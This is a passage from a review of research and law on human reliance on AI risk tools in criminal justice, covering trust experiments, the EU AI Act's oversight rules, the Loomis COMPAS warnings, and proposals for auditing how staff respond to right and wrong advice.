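In the second study, 211 participants heard from both the AI and the human adviser, who argued for opposite outcomes. There was again no significant difference in persuasion, although the disagreement could have led people to side with the human. The odds in favour of "no difference" were about six to one in both cases. Participants still approved of the AI less than of the human.

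| Average approval (0 to 100) | AI adviser | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| First study, parole | 54 | 62 |
| First study, insanity plea | 49 | 59 |
| Second study, parole | 51 | 62 |
| Second study, insanity plea | 45 | 69 |

The difference for parole in the first study narrowly missed statistical significance. The second study also measured trust on a scale from 0 to 5. Participants rated the AI slightly less competent and reliable than the human (3.1 against 3.5) and much less ethical and sincere (2.5 against 3.5). Lower trust in the AI's ethics and sincerity explained most of its lower approval. A single survey question about whether people "trust" an AI would combine both kinds of trust. Evidence that the AI is accurate would address only doubts about its competence and reliability.

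Aydin and Malle also report that neither approval nor trust correlated with how much people changed their support. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they describe the change as a rise or fall in support, and arguments against parole were meant to produce a fall. Unless they reversed the sign for those arguments, trusting participants who moved up would have cancelled out those who moved down, even if trust was related to the size of the change. The equal average shifts do not have this problem. People trusted the AI less but moved just as far, so a court that used trust ratings to predict the AI's influence would have underestimated it.

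The result may depend on the quality of the arguments, because participants could assess the reasons for themselves, whoever gave them. Trust in the source might matter more when people see only a risk score, with no reasons to assess.

### Why trust ratings cannot replace compliance

People can sensibly report low trust in an AI and still follow it often, because whether to follow it depends on their own accuracy as well as the AI's, and a trust rating covers only the AI's. For example, a juror who thinks an AI is only slightly better than chance may report little trust in it but should still follow it when they would otherwise be guessing.

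Trust ratings are somewhat useful for predicting behaviour. In the jail-term experiments by Kahr and colleagues, people who trusted the AI more relied on it more in later cases. But those participants rated a system they had just used, while respondents to most public surveys rate AI in courts generally. Even in the same research programme, a late error by the AI lowered trust without clearly lowering reliance.

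Trust ratings don't measure how people respond when an AI's advice is wrong. Staff in two courts could report the same high trust in an AI even if only one group caught its errors. Asking staff whether they would notice a mistake would not help much, because participants in several experiments misjudged their own accuracy.

Researchers could learn more by including cases with known outcomes in their surveys. Kennedy and colleagues came close to doing this, using real defendants from a county with records of who was later charged with a new crime. They report how much weight respondents gave the advice, but not whether respondents gave it more weight when it was right. Eight defendants would be too few for a firm answer, but the same design with more cases could measure both how much professionals trust the advice and how much they follow it when it is right or wrong.

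## What rules on human review of AI advice assume

Lawmakers and courts often deal with the risk of wrong AI advice by leaving the final decision to a person. This protects defendants only if that person can recognise wrong advice, or at least gives the advice less weight after a warning. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on the first assumption, and a Wisconsin ruling on the risk tool COMPAS relies on the second.

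### Article 14 of the AI Act

The AI Act imposes strict duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives examples, including systems that criminal courts, prisons and probation officers use to estimate the risk of reoffending. RisCanvi closely resembles the prison example, provided its weighted list of factors legally counts as AI. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page adds systems that help judges apply the law to the facts of a case. Systems that only transcribe hearings are not high-risk.

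Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

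These duties do not yet apply to risk tools. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including law enforcement and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Catalan prisons could therefore use RisCanvi until then without meeting Article 14, provided its design does not change significantly.

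Being able to reject wrong advice helps only if the reviewer can tell which advice is wrong. Staff at the American child-welfare hotline sometimes could when a technical fault had produced the wrong score. There is weaker evidence that people can spot a forecast that was calculated correctly but turns out to be wrong. The laypeople studied by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues agreed with a program's wrong predictions almost as often as with its right ones. An official can understand a tool's general limitations and still not know which of its ratings are wrong.

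Article 14 also assumes that people who know about automation bias will resist it. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, a general warning about AI errors reduced compliance with wrong advice once and made no clear difference the next time. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the prison decides how many files an official must review each day. The duty is also hard to enforce, because an inspector can check whether staff received training but not whether an official was thinking about automation bias when confirming a rating.

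The design of an AI tool does seem to affect how well people decide with its help. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charitable trust, describes a study of 24 Chinese attorneys who used AI to review contracts. They made more accurate decisions when the tool showed its confidence, compared the contract with templates and let them interact with its recommendations. The study was small, and contracts are easier to check than forecasts of reoffending.

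For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the Act does more than make reviewers aware of bias. It requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each person accepts 60% of wrong matches and 95% of right ones. If they judge independently, both will accept 36% of the wrong matches and about 90% of the right ones. The second check adds much less if the same resemblance misleads both people. EU or national law can waive the requirement for law enforcement where it considers two checks disproportionate.

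#### When review is only a formality

*Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for the French data protection authority, describes a case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union looked at what reviewers did in practice. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. Bank employees formally decided who received a loan, but according to Barot they never contested the score. In December 2023, the court treated the score itself as an automated decision.

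The same reasoning would cast doubt on human review in Catalan prisons, where staff agree with RisCanvi 97% of the time, but such high agreement does not by itself prove that staff defer to the tool. A court that looked only at the agreement rate could also mistake random rejections for careful review.

### The COMPAS warnings in *Loomis*

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS scores. Loomis had argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a tool whose supplier kept its method secret. The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS, but required any presentence report that includes the scores to warn them that:

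- the supplier treats the method as proprietary, so it does not disclose how the tool calculates scores
- the scores are based on group data and can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classifies minority offenders as higher risk
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, and no one had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population
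- its developers intended it for decisions by the corrections department, such as those on treatment and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge who considers a score must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

The warnings assume that a judge who reads them will reduce the weight given to the score by about the right amount. But none includes an error rate, so one judge could reasonably make a small adjustment and another could ignore the score. The warning about Wisconsin's population is the most informative, because it gives a reason to expect lower accuracy there than in the national sample. The warning about group data applies to every statistical forecast, including very good ones.

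In Álvarez Lafuente's mock-jury experiments, a similar warning about COMPAS did not reliably reduce the influence of a wrong verdict. Judges may understand such warnings better than his students did, but they may also stop reading a paragraph that appears in every report. None of the experiments described earlier tested the *Loomis* warnings on judges.

Requiring judges to give independent reasons also assumes that they know what they would have decided without the score. A file that mentions both a steady job and an earlier conviction can support either a lenient or a harsh sentence. A judge may sincerely cite the conviction without realising that the score made it seem more important.

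### Does oversight make bad tools acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the pretrial-risk experiments with Chen, examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot oversee algorithms as the policies expect. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise faulty tools without correcting them. An agency can defend a controversial tool by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and both the agency and the supplier can avoid responsibility for the harm the tool causes.

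Green would shift the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the tool.

The best argument for human review is that it can still catch some errors and keeps someone answerable. Reviewers often know facts that the tool does not use. In the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, some judges made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. A judge can also be required to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn the decision. Without a responsible person, a defendant may have no one to question.

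This reply gives good reasons to keep a human reviewer, but it does not answer Green's main point. A reviewer who catches some errors may also reject correct advice and do more harm than good. Answerability determines who must explain a mistake, but this does little for the defendant if the reviewer could not have noticed it. Answerability can also discourage officials from using their judgment because, as Barot notes, those who depart from the algorithm's advice may have to take responsibility.

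Green's objection applies less to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because under Article 14, oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. However, errors that remain after testing may be the hardest for a reviewer to see. An agency can keep human review and still accept Green's demand for evidence if it doesn't count the review as a safeguard until it has measured how well the review works.

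### Four practical measures

#### Recording a judgment before the advice

An agency could require officials to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. This takes time, because officials must assess the whole case without help. Sargeant describes social care managers who raised caseload targets after an AI transcription tool saved their staff time. If courts also raised caseloads when AI saved time, officials would have less time for a careful first judgment.

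Officials may also make a careless first judgment because they expect the tool to correct it, as Portela and colleagues suspected some of their participants did. Or they may defend their first answer too stubbornly. Barot warns that people can find it hard to change a decision they have already made. The mock-jury experiments did not show a clear benefit from judging first, so the strongest reason to have officials do so is that it leaves a record for auditors.

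Barot also describes an arrangement like the one Agudo and colleagues proposed, but the third party who resolves disagreements ideally does not know which answer came from the AI. The third party's workload depends on how often the person and the AI disagree. When Dane County's judges did not see the PSA recommendation, they disagreed with it in 30% of cases, all of which the third party would have had to examine. The third party would still miss cases in which the judge and the tool made the same mistake.

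The AI Act does not require officials to judge first, but it is more lenient towards some systems that are used only after an official has reached a judgment. For example, the European Commission describes an AI that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft has missed. This system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it does not suggest answers or otherwise influence the findings. Tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending cannot use this exemption, because they profile people.

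#### Disclosing error rates by type

An agency could tell staff how often high and low ratings each turn out wrong, but it would have to follow people up after release and repeat the study as the population changes. The figures can go out of date even faster for tools based on large language models. Sargeant points out that suppliers update these models often, sometimes with little notice, and that a newer version may do worse on some tasks.

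People can also misread the figures, as AlgorithmWatch did with RisCanvi's sensitivity. Counts are clearer. For example, staff could read that 18 of every 100 people rated medium or high reoffended, compared with about 5 of every 100 rated low. But an official who learns that the other 82 people rated medium or high did not reoffend may start lowering ratings indiscriminately.

#### Practice cases with known answers

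Practicing on old cases gives staff feedback on outcomes, which they rarely get at work. The agency must pay for the staff's time and assemble files with reliable outcomes. Most of those files will concern people whom officials chose to release, so the practice may not prepare staff for the cases in which they are most inclined to refuse release.

A short exercise can also mislead trainees about how accurate a tool is. If the tool is right 90% of the time, about 8% of trainees would see at least two errors in five randomly chosen cases, and might conclude that the tool is poor. Trainers could include extra errors so that everyone learns what they look like. They would then have to explain that errors are less common in real work, or trainees would learn to reject too much advice.

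#### Auditing right and wrong advice separately

An audit can test whether the other measures work. Auditors would compare the tool's ratings with later outcomes, then calculate how often staff agreed with the right ratings and how often they agreed with the wrong ones. If staff had recorded their own judgments first, auditors could also see how much the advice changed those judgments.

| Tool's rating (invented data) | Cases | Staff agreed before seeing it | Staff agreed after seeing it |
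|---|---|---|---|
| High, and the person reoffended | 120 | 78 (65%) | 102 (85%) |
| High, but the person did not reoffend | 180 | 72 (40%) | 126 (70%) |
| Low, and the person did not reoffend | 630 | 504 (80%) | 567 (90%) |
| Low, but the person reoffended | 70 | 42 (60%) | 56 (80%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 696 (70%) | 851 (85%) |

The advice seems to help a little overall, since staff are right in 718 cases before seeing it and 737 afterwards. But all of the improvement comes from cases the tool rates low, where staff get 49 more right. In cases it rates high, they get 30 fewer right, because they accept 24 more correct ratings but 54 more wrong ones.

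The agency could respond by telling staff to keep their first judgment whenever the tool gives a high rating. Compared with their final judgments in the table, staff would then wrongly rate 54 fewer people as high risk but miss 24 more reoffenders. The agency has to decide whether that exchange is worthwhile, and it cannot do so just by counting correct judgments, because someone who rated all 1,000 people low would be right 810 times.

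Real audits would have missing outcomes. Suppose half of the people whose high ratings staff confirmed stayed in prison, so nobody could learn whether they would have reoffended. If auditors left these people out, staff would appear to have accepted 74% of correct high ratings and 54% of wrong ones, when the true figures were 85% and 70%, so they would look more independent of the AI than they were. Auditors could reduce this problem by following people until their release, but that might take years, and people may change in prison.

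Small samples also make agreement rates imprecise. Only 70 people in the example received a wrong low rating, so the 80% agreement rate for that group has a margin of error of about nine points. An office that handled 100 similar cases would have only about seven wrong low ratings, too few for a useful estimate of agreement.

An audit can also change how staff behave. If managers punish agreement with wrong advice, staff can protect themselves by rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong, and the audit would then show less agreement with right advice. Managers should avoid using the results to discipline individuals, because an official who accepted a low risk rating may have made a reasonable decision even if the person later reoffended.

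### Current practice in the United Kingdom

Sargeant identified 45 AI tools in use or in development in British justice, mostly outside the criminal courts, and found public evaluations for only a small minority. Government policy and guidance for judges treat human oversight as the main safeguard. Yet Sargeant found no evaluation of a tool deployed in the UK that tested whether this oversight works. The review does not focus on criminal justice, but Sargeant writes that the same conditions exist there, including untested oversight.

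Evaluators of two Home Office pilots of AI tools for asylum casework looked for over-reliance by interviewing staff. None of those interviewed about the summarising tool thought its summaries had influenced their decisions, and the interviews about the other tool did not suggest over-reliance. But people can be influenced without noticing, and the evaluators acknowledged that these were self-reports and that a full rollout would need continued monitoring. Comparing decisions made with and without the summaries would have provided stronger evidence.

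Sargeant also warns that legal data rarely contains a known right answer. An audit of reoffending forecasts can wait to see who reoffends, but an audit of asylum decisions or sentences might have to use a panel of experts who judge the cases without seeing the AI's advice. Those experts may disagree with one another or make the same mistakes.

PROBabLE Futures, a project funded through Responsible AI UK, is designing two mock criminal trials to test how AI output presented as evidence, such as a transcript or a facial recognition match, holds up under cross-examination. The mock jurors in earlier experiments instead received an AI's opinion on guilt. The team's undated announcement, online by July 2026, scheduled the trials for "the end of this year and into next".

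To prepare, the team consulted experts in policing, law, psychology, linguistics and the AI industry. The experts often thought that a case's weakness would be in the investigation around the AI, and that arguments about the technology could distract jurors from that weakness. They were more comfortable with AI transcription, which people can check against the recording, than with object recognition based on a witness's description.

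Cross-examination by the opposing lawyer could help jurors notice an AI's mistakes, but in most experiments mock jurors have to find them alone. A skilled lawyer can also make jurors doubt correct evidence. To measure both effects, researchers could show the same trial to many juries and randomly vary whether the AI evidence is correct and whether a lawyer challenges it. Two trials with one jury each would be too few to estimate how often jurors accept correct and incorrect AI evidence.
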